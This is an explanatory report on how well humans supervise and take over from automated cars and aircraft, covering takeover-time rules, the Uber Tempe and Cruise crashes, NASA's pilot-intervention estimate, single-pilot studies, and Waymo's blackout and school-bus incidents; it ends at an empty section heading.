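UN Regulation 157 sets rules for automated lane-keeping systems, which are Level 3 systems for motorways and similar roads. It came into force in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 kilometres per hour, which an amendment later raised to 130. The system issues a "transition demand" when the driver must take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally a controlled stop with the hazard lights on. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand begins, though a severe failure can shorten this wait. For a foreseeable event, such as the end of the motorway, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop by itself before reaching it.

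Ten seconds is more time than most experiments have given drivers to take over. *Highly automated driving*, a simulator study in which drivers could be reading from a side screen, allowed eight seconds, and many earlier studies allowed between three and seven. Zhang and colleagues cite two reviews on how much time is enough. According to one, less than seven seconds is too little for a fully distracted driver. According to the other, ten seconds seems adequate.

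Almost everyone would at least touch the controls within ten seconds. Suppose, for illustration, that takeover times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and have the long tail of slow responses usual for reaction times (a log-normal distribution). About one takeover in 375 would then take longer than ten seconds, or about 2,700 in a million.

Those drivers would not necessarily crash, because the car would already be stopping. This stop is the regulation's most important protection, and it makes the ten seconds quite different from the time available to a pilot or to the monitor of a test car. Stopping in a lane of fast traffic is risky, but less risky than continuing with nobody in control.

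A quick but badly informed response may be the greater danger. At 130 kilometres per hour the car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds, and Pipkorn's drivers were still looking away from the road more than usual after ten seconds. The regulation partly addresses this. If the driver responds to a demand by taking hold of the wheel, the system must confirm that the driver is attentive, for instance from the direction of their gaze, before it hands over control. It must also check regularly, before any demand, that the driver is present and awake. But gaze did not distinguish safe drivers from unsafe ones on Victor's test track.

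Ten seconds seems to be enough for most people to resume driving on a clear road, but they may not understand a complicated road situation in that time.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with an automated driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety monitor sat behind the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructed the crash from the car's sensor records and a camera pointed at the monitor.

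The monitor had finished three weeks of training and driven this route 73 times in automated mode. Uber required monitors to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake, and banned phones. But the monitor's own phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, the monitor spent 34% of the time looking down towards where the phone lay. One of those glances, on the same stretch of road one lap earlier, lasted 26.5 seconds.

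| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What the monitor did |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drove at about 44 mph | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian and classed her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other"; predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classed her as a bicycle | Looking down |
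| 1.5 | Classed her as an unknown object partly in the way, and planned to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and began a one-second pause | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still pausing | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gently | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Disengaged | Began to steer left |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour, and the monitor braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

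The software detected the pedestrian in good time but could not classify her consistently. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Uber also hadn't designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company's monitors routinely encountered them.

Uber's engineers deliberately added the one-second pause because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During the pause, the system checked the hazard and relied on the monitor to take over if needed, but it did not alert the monitor when the pause began. If the car could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limit after the pause, it would not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

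Uber had also set the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian walked. The car's standard braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two people in each car to one. The second person had sat in the passenger seat, noting unusual events on a laptop. Uber replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the remaining person, the monitor, which let it put more cars on the road. Uber had cameras pointing at its monitors but rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 monitors using phones. It retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine.

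The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. It gave the monitor's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. It called the distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and concluded that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. It noted that investigators had already found inattention and overreliance on automation in two crashes of cars with Level 2 systems, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018.

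These findings support different conclusions about blame. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* argues that judgements of fault should consider what a supervising driver can realistically do, because drivers need time to regain awareness and a sudden failure may not leave enough. That argument applies better to a driver whose mind has wandered than to one who chose to stream television. But a company that employs 254 monitors in one city, as Uber did in Tempe, can be sure that some will break the rules.

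### Cameras, training, second monitors and shorter shifts

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, it had brought back the second person, kept Volvo's braking on, removed the one-second pause and cut its top speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour. A new camera alerted monitors who looked away for several seconds and reported them to their supervisor. Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. Supporters of human monitors usually propose similar measures in response to the evidence above, and some are more convincing than others.

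Cameras are good at detecting when people look away from the road. More than 20 minutes before the Tempe crash, the monitor looked away for 26.5 seconds. A camera system working in real time would have detected this, and a supervisor could have stopped the car. The system would have helped much less with the last glance alone. The monitor looked down about six seconds before impact, and hard braking had to begin about two seconds before impact to stop the car in time. An alert after three seconds of looking down would have left about one second to look up, understand the scene and start braking.

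A camera also cannot see what a driver expects. The drivers on Victor's test track had their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, which is all that most monitoring systems check. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) examined 54 of those drivers for signs that could predict who would crash, and found three patterns in their behaviour before the obstacle appeared. A camera system might therefore be able to detect when a driver has mentally handed over to the car. But an algorithm built from a few dozen people needs testing on new drivers before anyone relies on it.

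Training works best when it includes surprises. In Landman (2018), pilots who had practised in unpredictable, varied scenarios coped better with an unexpected situation than pilots who had practised in predictable ones, and the two groups did equally well on familiar tasks. Casner and colleagues found that pilots whose airlines had them practise puzzling instrument readings did no better with the three faults, perhaps because they always practised the same few readings. Airlines could adopt Landman's approach fairly cheaply, since they already pay for the simulator time. It is less useful against inattention, because skill doesn't help a monitor who is looking at a phone.

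The main benefit of having a second person monitoring may be that it is harder for either one to watch television unnoticed. The second person may help less than one would hope in catching errors, because two people who trust the same reliable system can both stop checking it. In 2001 Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues reported that two-person crews in a simulated cockpit were about as likely as lone pilots to be misled by faulty automation.

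Shorter shifts help with tiredness, and Mackworth found that alternating half-hour watches with half-hour rests prevented the decline he had measured. A four-hour limit is far longer than those watches. The Tempe monitor had been on duty for about 45 minutes, and the automated system had been driving continuously for only 19 minutes. The drivers who crashed in Victor's study did so after 30 minutes. Limits short enough to prevent such lapses would require several monitors per car, which only a test programme could afford.

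Joost de Winter and colleagues have studied a different arrangement, in which the person drives and the automation serves as the backup. In some versions of their simulator experiment, which had 91 participants, the car took over some of the control when an eye tracker detected distraction. The driver stays in practice and aware of the road, while the computer does the monitoring, since it doesn't get bored. Volvo's automatic braking already works roughly this way. The arrangement is no use to a test crew, though, because their job is to find out how the automation drives on its own.

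## Do pilots prevent more accidents than they cause?

The experiments and crashes described so far show how people fail when they have to take over. They leave out the flights on which a pilot spots a problem early, deals with it and lands on time. Nobody can keep a full list of the accidents that pilots prevent, so the large share of crashes involving human error can't show that aircraft would be safer without people.

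In the NASA report *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues compare this gap with a problem from the Second World War. Analysts plotted the bullet holes on bombers that had returned, and planned to add armour where the holes were thickest. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that bombers hit in other places had not come back, so the armour belonged where the survivors had no holes. Airline safety has the reverse problem, because its records mainly cover the aircraft that crashed. Pilots and controllers also told the NASA team that they had little reason to report their successes, since coping with small disruptions is part of the job.

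### How NASA got to 157,000

Jon Holbrook, who led that research, tried to estimate how often pilots intervene to keep flights safe, which accident records leave out. NASA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article for the magazine of the Air Line Pilots Association, gives his result as more than 157,000 interventions for every time human error contributes to an accident.

Holbrook's 2019 slides, *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, give the four inputs. The first two, from Boeing's statistics, are 244 million jet departures and 388 accidents worldwide from 2007 to 2016. The third comes from the psychologists Douglas Wiegmann and Scott Shappell, who wrote in 2001 that human error was implicated in 70% to 80% of civil and military accidents. Holbrook used 80%. The fourth, from the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), is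 that pilots manage an aircraft malfunction on 20% of normal flights. The group included the FAA, manufacturers, airlines, pilots and researchers.

Human error therefore played a part in about 310 accidents (80% of 388), and pilots managed malfunctions on about 48.8 million flights that ended safely (20% of 244 million). That is roughly 157,000 such flights for every accident involving human error. Using 70% instead of 80% would raise the ratio to about 180,000, so the choice of percentage makes little difference.

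The 20% figure matters much more. It comes from observers who sat in the cockpit on 9,155 flights around the world and noted anything that made the crew's work harder. The working group reported that malfunctions were "a threat" on 20% of these flights. It defined a threat as something that can complicate a flight and potentially reduce its safety margins, so a faulty radio could count as well as an engine fire. Bad weather was a threat on almost 60% of flights, but the group noted that the observers' data did not distinguish mild weather from severe.

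Later accounts describe the same 20% in stronger terms. Holbrook and colleagues wrote that these malfunctions required the crew to intervene, and the 2024 article counted each one as an intervention that kept the flight safe. The observers' data don't support counting them that way. NASA calls the calculation a "thought exercise", but readers who see only the ratio could easily mistake it for a count of accidents prevented.

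### How many malfunctions would have become accidents?

A fair comparison would count the accidents pilots prevent against the accidents they cause. That requires knowing what share of those 48.8 million malfunctions would have ended in an accident if no pilot had acted. Nobody has measured that share, but this table shows how the answer depends on it.

| Share of malfunctions that would have become accidents | Accidents prevented in ten years | Prevented for each accident involving human error |
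|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 48,800 | 157 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,880 | 16 |
| 1 in 157,000 | 310 | 1 |
| 1 in 1 million | 49 | 0.16 |

NASA's figure is therefore more useful as a break-even point. If more than one in 157,000 malfunctions would have caused an accident without the pilots, then pilots prevented more accidents than human error contributed to.

Pilots probably prevent more accidents than they cause through their handling of engine failures alone. If an airliner engine shuts down in flight once in every 200,000 hours of running, and an average flight lasts two and a half hours with two engines, there is one shutdown in every 40,000 flights, or about 6,100 over the decade. A twin-engined jet can fly safely on one engine, but in most of today's airliners somebody has to bring it down to a lower altitude, choose an airport and set up the landing. If even one in ten of those aircraft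 would have crashed without a pilot, pilots prevented about 610 accidents, nearly twice the 310 they caused.

The estimate also leaves out much of what pilots do, such as avoiding storms, catching controllers' mistakes and correcting each other. According to the working group, crews complete only one flight in ten as originally planned and entered in the flight computer. "Human error" also includes mistakes by mechanics and controllers, so the pilots' own share of the 310 accidents is smaller.

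Pilots almost certainly prevent more accidents than they cause if the alternative is the same aircraft with nobody at the controls. But that comparison favors pilots, because engineers assumed they would be there when designing these aircraft. The working group wrote that the aviation system "is designed to rely on" pilots to reduce risk. An aircraft built to fly without them would have software to handle an engine failure, and the useful comparison is between a crew and that software. No such airliner has a safety record yet.

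Malfunctions were a factor in 15% of the accidents the working group reviewed, slightly less than the 20% of ordinary flights that had one. This difference is hard to interpret because crews may deal with malfunctions so well that the malfunctions add little risk, or most malfunctions may be trivial. The two figures also come from different methods, since investigators list only the problems they think contributed to a crash. Malfunctions were a factor in more than half of the 20 major incidents the group studied, which it regarded as cases where pilots had successfully dealt with the risk. Those incidents are much better evidence of pilots' value than the 20% figure.

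Researchers can also look for prevented trouble in flight recorder data. Holbrook and colleagues studied 1,000 flights, half of which were too fast as they descended through 1,000 feet. They trained an algorithm to recognise the conditions that usually came before this, then searched the other 500 flights for times when the same conditions appeared and then went away. On one flight the pilot had selected a lower speed in time, and on another the pilot had slowed the descent. Flying too fast at 1,000 feet is much less serious than crashing, and the recorder doesn't show why the pilot acted, but airlines could use the method to count corrections that nobody now reports.

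### Accident rates and fly-by-wire

Supporters of more automation can point out that the most automated airliners have the fewest fatal accidents. In its yearly accident analysis, Airbus sorts jets into four generations. The first were the early jets of the 1950s, and the second had better autopilots. The third, from the early 1980s, added electronic displays and flight management computers. The fourth, which began with the A320, added fly-by-wire and its protections.

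Over the ten years to the mid-2020s, third-generation jets had roughly one fatal accident per 10 million flights, and fourth-generation jets had about one per 25 to 30 million. These accidents are so rare that a single crash, such as that of an Air India Boeing 787 in June 2025, visibly changes the fourth-generation rate.

Boeing's figures for individual types make the role of fly-by-wire less clear. This table gives approximate rates for each type from its entry into service to the early 2020s.

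| Aircraft | Entered service | Fly-by-wire protections | Fatal crashes that destroyed the aircraft, per million departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 707 | 1958 | No | About 4 |
| Boeing 737-100 and -200 | 1968 | No | About 0.9 |
| Boeing 737-300, -400 and -500 | 1984 | No | About 0.25 |
| Boeing 737-600 to -900 | 1997 | No | A little under 0.1 |
| Airbus A320 family | 1988 | Yes | A little under 0.1 |

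The 737's accident rate fell by about 90% over three versions, none of which had fly-by-wire protections, and the third version had about the same rate as the A320. Over the same period, engines became more reliable, airlines installed better terrain warning systems, and crews trained more in working together. Fly-by-wire protections probably prevent some accidents, since fourth-generation jets lose control in flight much less often than older ones, but they are one of several improvements.

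The A320 also had a poor start, with three crashes between 1988 and 1992, at Habsheim in France, near Bangalore and near Strasbourg. In the first two, the crew let the aircraft get too low and slow. In the third, they probably selected the wrong descent mode. Airbus then changed a confusing display, and airlines learned to train pilots for the new cockpit. The A320's later safety record therefore reflects what crews and engineers learned, as well as the original computers.

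All these airliners had at least two pilots, so the figures on how well crews and automation do together can't show how the same automation would have done with one pilot or none.

### When a pilot collapses

Some direct evidence on the value of a second pilot comes from US accident data for 1980 to 1989, cited in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025). Pilots became incapacitated 51 times on scheduled airline flights, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely each time. On charter and other on-demand flights, this happened 32 times and led to 32 deaths, all on aircraft with one pilot.

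This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. A lone pilot who felt faint, recovered and landed might never have appeared in accident data. The charter aircraft were also small and had none of the emergency systems that a manufacturer would now fit to a single-pilot airliner. Still, most of those 51 flights would probably have crashed if the pilot who collapsed had been alone.

### The European study of one pilot in cruise

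The report on single-pilot operations was part of a larger project for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The project mainly examined extended minimum crew operations, in which one pilot flies long stretches of the cruise while the other sleeps. Manufacturers had told the agency that modern automation would make this possible. Long-haul flights now carry a third or fourth pilot so that the crew can take turns resting, and the proposal could reduce the number of pilots on board.

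Rutten, Zon and Roelen brought the findings together in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (June 2025). They examined about 25 situations, from a routine radio call to a fire, and asked what would change if one pilot faced each of them alone. They drew on earlier research, interviews with manufacturers, a survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. For the experiments, they assumed that one pilot would be alone for 150 minutes, including the time the other pilot needed to wake up, recover and hear a briefing.

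Researchers used an A320 simulator to study sleepiness and boredom. The pilots flying alone found the workload comfortable, but 80% of the crews reported high fatigue. Several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off. When the researchers cut the rest period short, crews found it hard to work as a team again, partly because the returning pilot had just woken up and had missed everything since leaving the cockpit.

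These crews handled an engine fire just as well as crews whose rest had not been interrupted. But the resting pilot had already been awake and back in the cockpit for less than three minutes when the fire began, so the experiment didn't test a fire that starts while one pilot is asleep. It also had few participants.

In the other experiment, lone pilots in an A350 simulator dealt with system failures and a sick passenger. Their workload could become high during a complex failure, though it varied a lot between crews, and pilots considered a working autopilot essential. Those who called their colleague back early in the medical emergency had an easier time than those who waited. One pilot chose an unsuitable airport to divert to, and the crew found the mistake only after the second pilot had returned and they had reviewed the decision together. A second pilot is there to catch this kind of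 error, though one case in a small experiment can't show how often it happens.

The study found four main difficulties, and the evidence for them varies.

In a 1971 simulator study, pilots pretended to be subtly unwell, and their fellow pilots took about 90 seconds on average to notice that something was wrong, with individual times ranging from 30 seconds to four minutes. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could match a fellow pilot, who can notice sweating or odd behaviour and ask a question. A cabin crew member could look in every 15 minutes, but would then take seven and a half minutes on average to discover a sudden collapse, and cargo flights often have no cabin crew. Milder incapacitation may also be common. Pilots in the project's survey reported noticing incapacitation in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 flight hours, although the survey didn't define the term and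 many of the cases were probably tiredness.

Earlier research found that grogginess after sleep, called sleep inertia, can last up to 35 minutes, but the A320 experiment found that it had no effect on how crews performed. The proposed procedure would keep a newly woken pilot away from the controls and out of decisions for a fixed time. Most pilots in the A350 experiment had trouble following it, and several called it unrealistic in an emergency, especially if the person waking up was the captain. A loss of cabin pressure would be worse, because a person at 35,000 feet typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, and the sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand the danger and put on a mask in that time.

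Software can do some predictable checks, such as whether a number is within limits, but Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that replaces a second pilot's check on every decision. A pilot flying alone would have to check his or her own work, and people who do that often repeat their mistakes.

Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between toilet breaks on average, but the lone pilot would have to stay strapped in for two and a half. A pilot who couldn't wait would have to hand control to a colleague who had just woken up. This would happen far more often than an engine fire.

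### What the study concluded

Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". The manufacturers, who want the rules changed, have to show that the proposal would be as safe as current practice, and the researchers could not show this with the evidence they had. They did not find that the proposal would cause accidents, or estimate how many it might cause.

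Some of that evidence was missing because the manufacturers withheld it. They said the new aircraft would monitor the pilot's condition and help with briefings, but they didn't give the researchers details of how these systems worked. The researchers repeatedly give this as the reason they could not estimate the systems' effectiveness. A manufacturer with a good monitoring system could therefore reasonably say that the study never tested it. But companies that want approval will have to show someone the details, and pilots and passengers have no reason to assume that an undisclosed system works.

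EASA accepted the result and noted that it was based on the current cockpit design. The agency plans to develop a "smart cockpit" that would reduce workload and monitor pilots' alertness, and to use it first with two pilots. It would consider smaller crews only after the equipment had proved its value in normal service. This order seems right, because flights with two pilots can reveal how often the system misses a drowsy pilot or raises a false alarm while the second pilot is still there to cover for its mistakes.

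Ferraiuolo (2025), in *Final report on stakeholder engagement*, lists Airbus, Dassault and Embraer among the organisations the project consulted. These manufacturers argue that one pilot already flies alone at times, because European rules let the other nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes during a quiet part of the flight. They would add automatic emergency descents, automatic avoidance of other aircraft and help from the ground. In 2021 Reuters reported that Airbus and Cathay Pacific were working on such a scheme for the A350, with flights possible from 2025. That date has passed, and the rule requiring two pilots is still in force.

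The savings may also be smaller than they look. Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit unless regulators also changed the limits on pilots' working hours, and they saw no sign of such a change. Under the existing limits, airlines would have to pay for new equipment and training but could not use their crews for longer.

### NASA's single-pilot experiment

NASA had already tested smaller crews in a Boeing 737-800 simulator. In a study that Randall Bailey and colleagues reported in 2017, airline pilots flew normal flights and dealt with system failures. Some flew with both pilots on duty throughout, some started with one of the two resting, and some flew alone.

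Pilots flying alone had a much higher workload, and rated their performance and the safety of the flight much lower. But every crew in every arrangement overcame the failures. Supporters of single-pilot flight can fairly say that the lone pilots coped in a cockpit designed for two, without new equipment to help them.

The result is weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if crews lost control once in every 1,000 serious failures, a rate far too high for an airline, there would probably be no crashes in an experiment with a few dozen flights. The pilots were also awake, healthy and expecting something to go wrong. Their high workload suggests they had less capacity left for a second problem, such as a storm over the airport they had chosen.

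### Germanwings 9525

Pilots sometimes crash aircraft deliberately. On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings flight 9525, an A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the cockpit. The co-pilot locked the door and set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet. The aircraft descended steadily for about ten minutes while the captain tried to break in, then hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The co-pilot had a serious mental illness that he had hidden from the airline. None of the aircraft's protections intervened, because the autopilot was flying normally towards the altitude he had chosen.

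Accident statistics usually leave out deliberate crashes, so NASA's estimate probably doesn't count this one as harm caused by people. Adding it would barely change the 310. It matters more for fourth-generation jets, the newest, which have so few ordinary fatal accidents that one deliberate crash can account for a large share of a decade's deaths.

The Germanwings crash supports building aircraft that no single person on board can crash, but not leaving one pilot alone in cruise, since the co-pilot could act only because the captain had left the cockpit. EASA responded by recommending that airlines keep at least two people in the cockpit at all times, then relaxed the advice in 2016. Extended minimum crew operations would routinely give a lone pilot the same opportunity for more than two hours at a time.

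Software can prevent some crashes of this kind. Since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with a system that takes over and pulls up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and credits it with saving about a dozen pilots. People can rarely count prevented accidents, but they can count these because the system acts only at the last moment and records what it did. However, the pilot can override it, and an airliner's version would have to stop a pilot determined to crash without stopping one landing in an emergency.

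### Aircraft that can land themselves in an emergency

Some small aircraft can now land themselves if their only pilot collapses. The electronics company Garmin won US approval for its Autoland system in 2020. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start automatically if the pilot stops responding. It chooses a runway based on the weather, terrain and remaining fuel, broadcasts its plan over the radio, then lands, brakes and shuts down the engine.

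Autoland's first reported use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The system started by itself and landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. There were two pilots and no passengers on board. According to the operator, both pilots had put on oxygen masks and could have flown the aircraft, but they left the system on because the weather was poor and the situation was complicated. Early reports of an incapacitated pilot were based on the system's automatic radio messages.

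The landing shows that the system can work outside a test, but not that it can rescue passengers whose pilot has collapsed, and one success is little evidence of how often it would fail. The system could still have changed the outcome for many of the lone charter pilots of the 1980s. It might also have helped in 2005, when both pilots of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 lost consciousness because the cabin had not pressurised. The aircraft flew on autopilot until it ran out of fuel and crashed near Athens, killing all 121 people on board.

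Airbus tested similar functions for airliners on an A350 in 2023, including an automatic diversion and landing. If manufacturers can make them reliable enough, a lone pilot's collapse would no longer mean losing the aircraft, which would greatly weaken one of the strongest arguments for a second pilot. Such a system would not prevent errors like the one in the A350 experiment, where a pilot who was awake and healthy chose the wrong diversion airport.

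## Is remote help enough when a driverless vehicle is stuck?

Unlike an aircraft whose pilot collapses, a driverless taxi can usually stop, so for the car and its passengers, a slow reply from a remote agent should mostly just cause a delay. But a stopped car can keep an ambulance from reaching someone else, and remote agents can't help if the software never contacts them.

### The San Francisco power cut

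On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes requested confirmation from a remote agent before crossing, and the car waited for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment. The checks had worked in smaller power cuts, when fewer cars needed an answer at once.

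For the first few hours the cars had little trouble with dark traffic signals, according to Waymo. At about 5 p.m. requests for remote help rose far above normal and replies slowed. Cars waiting for an answer sat at junctions and added to the congestion. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Somebody might have had to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if agents deal with each car separately.

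Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response, later told city supervisors that the company had waited because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the state's definition of needing outside help. That works out at about two stops per car, although KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transport planning agency, both treated the figure as the number of stalled cars. Waymo says the total includes some ordinary waits in traffic. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops. KQED reported that Waymo's roadside staff and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars.

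### How long a queue takes to clear

Suppose 1,000 cars request help at the same moment, each request takes 30 seconds, and 70 agents share the work. Each agent would have about 430 seconds of work, so the queue would take about seven minutes to clear. Clearing it in one minute would take 500 agents, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day.

This calculation shows how a short question can cause a long wait, but it doesn't fully explain what happened in San Francisco. Even if the cars had requested help at all 7,000 dark signals, answering each request in 30 seconds would have taken about 58 hours of agents' time, or less than an hour for 70 people. The requests must have bunched together, taken much longer than 30 seconds, or reached only some of the agents, who were also serving other cities.

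Poor mobile coverage may have made the delays worse. LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* quotes a Waymo spokesperson saying that the power cut's "impact on local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations. If the connection was the main problem, hiring more agents would have made little difference. Waymo hasn't published enough detail to show whether it was.

Waymo has since changed its software and procedures. Staff now get an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and they can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there request fewer confirmations. Cooper also told supervisors that the company had improved its staffing for major incidents, but he couldn't say how many people it had added.

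The software change seems more useful than extra staff, because it removes most of the questions. A driver in each car would also have kept it moving, since drivers can cross at a dark signal without permission. But Waymo would have needed hundreds of drivers in that area to avoid a problem it can probably fix with software.

An earthquake would be harder to handle, because it could close roads and knock out mobile networks as well as traffic lights. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require proof that companies can handle an earthquake. San Francisco has asked the state to make companies write emergency plans and rehearse them with local agencies.

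### Other fleets that stopped

Cruise had the same problem on a smaller scale. In June 2022 more than a dozen of its cars blocked a San Francisco street for about two hours, reportedly after losing contact with a company server. In August 2023 about ten stopped in the city's North Beach district, and Cruise blamed a music festival for overloading the mobile network.

In a larger stoppage on 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go taxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, China. Police said the preliminary cause was a system failure, and some passengers reported waiting for more than an hour. China's guideline of one remote operator for every three taxis would help little if a fault also prevented operators from moving the cars.

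These failures are difficult for field crews too, because a company with enough staff to fetch a few cars an hour can't fetch 100 at once. The best protection is probably a car that can pull over without a connection. Several companies say their cars can do this, but many of the stranded cars in San Francisco and Wuhan stopped in traffic.

### The school bus in Austin

The agents in San Francisco answered late, and an agent in Austin, Texas, gave a wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account of the Austin incident, based partly on the bus's cameras.

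At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a five-lane road to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to wait. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Its software sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, but nobody was hurt.

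The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites the Austin case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurance that their software would refuse unsafe advice. The software had requested help because it could not determine with confidence whether the bus's signals were on, so it had no firm basis for overruling the agent.

Markey's staff also asked whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or saw an out-of-date picture. The agent worked in Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines doesn't explain the mistake. A split-second delay doesn't explain it either, because the bus's signals were on the whole time.

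A person on board might not have done better. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved off. The NTSB calls them passenger vehicles, and they presumably had human drivers. A trained safety monitor would probably have waited, but a trained agent should have waited too. Waymo could reduce the risk by having the car stay put unless two agents agree that the signals are off, though this would sometimes hold up traffic.

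### The recall and the new federal query

Most of the school bus cases that led to Waymo's December 2025 recall had a different cause. Waymo programs its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed the way the cars predict what others will do. Some cars stopped for a school bus, wrongly calculated that they were blocking it, and drove on to clear the road.

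Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. It updated the affected cars between 5 and 17 November and then filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles. The fault could occur without any mistake by a remote agent, and more agents would not have prevented it, because the software's confidence was high enough for the car to proceed.

Austin's school district documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop running its cars when students were getting on and off buses. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* reports that Waymo refused and notes that the company could also have put safety drivers in the cars. That would have been a reasonable temporary measure, since the risky hours were short and predictable.

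On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether an earlier fix was adequate. NHTSA said that most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The NTSB is also investigating one of these later incidents, in which a Waymo car passed a school bus on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

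The fix did not end the problem, but NHTSA's statement doesn't show that it failed completely. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months. Much more time has passed since the fix, and Waymo's fleet has grown, so incidents could have become rarer per mile even though most came after the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the total count is not public and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. NHTSA will look for the causes of the later incidents, which could show how many involved an agent's answer.

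### The Cruise crash

The most serious failure of this kind involved a driverless Cruise taxi in central San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi braked but ran over her, then stopped.

The car's software had lost track of the woman and wrongly classified the impact as a collision with the side of the car. The car was supposed to pull over after such a collision, so it drove forward about 20 feet, at up to about 7 miles per hour, with the woman underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

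Pulling over is usually the safe response, but here it made a bad accident worse within seconds, before a remote agent could have studied the scene and intervened. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise, concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. This is one of the clearest cases in which a person at the wheel would have done better.

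Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responds after a collision. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash and accused the company of withholding information about the dragging.

Remote help worked better after a Waymo crash in Santa Monica in January 2026. According to the NTSB, a Waymo car braking from 17 miles per hour hit a schoolchild on foot, who walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The car stopped and stayed in its lane. An agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police. The car was right to stay still until after the 911 call, though this case was easier than Cruise's because the child was no longer near the car. A person on board could also have got out to help the child, which a remote agent cannot do.

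### Crashes during remote driving

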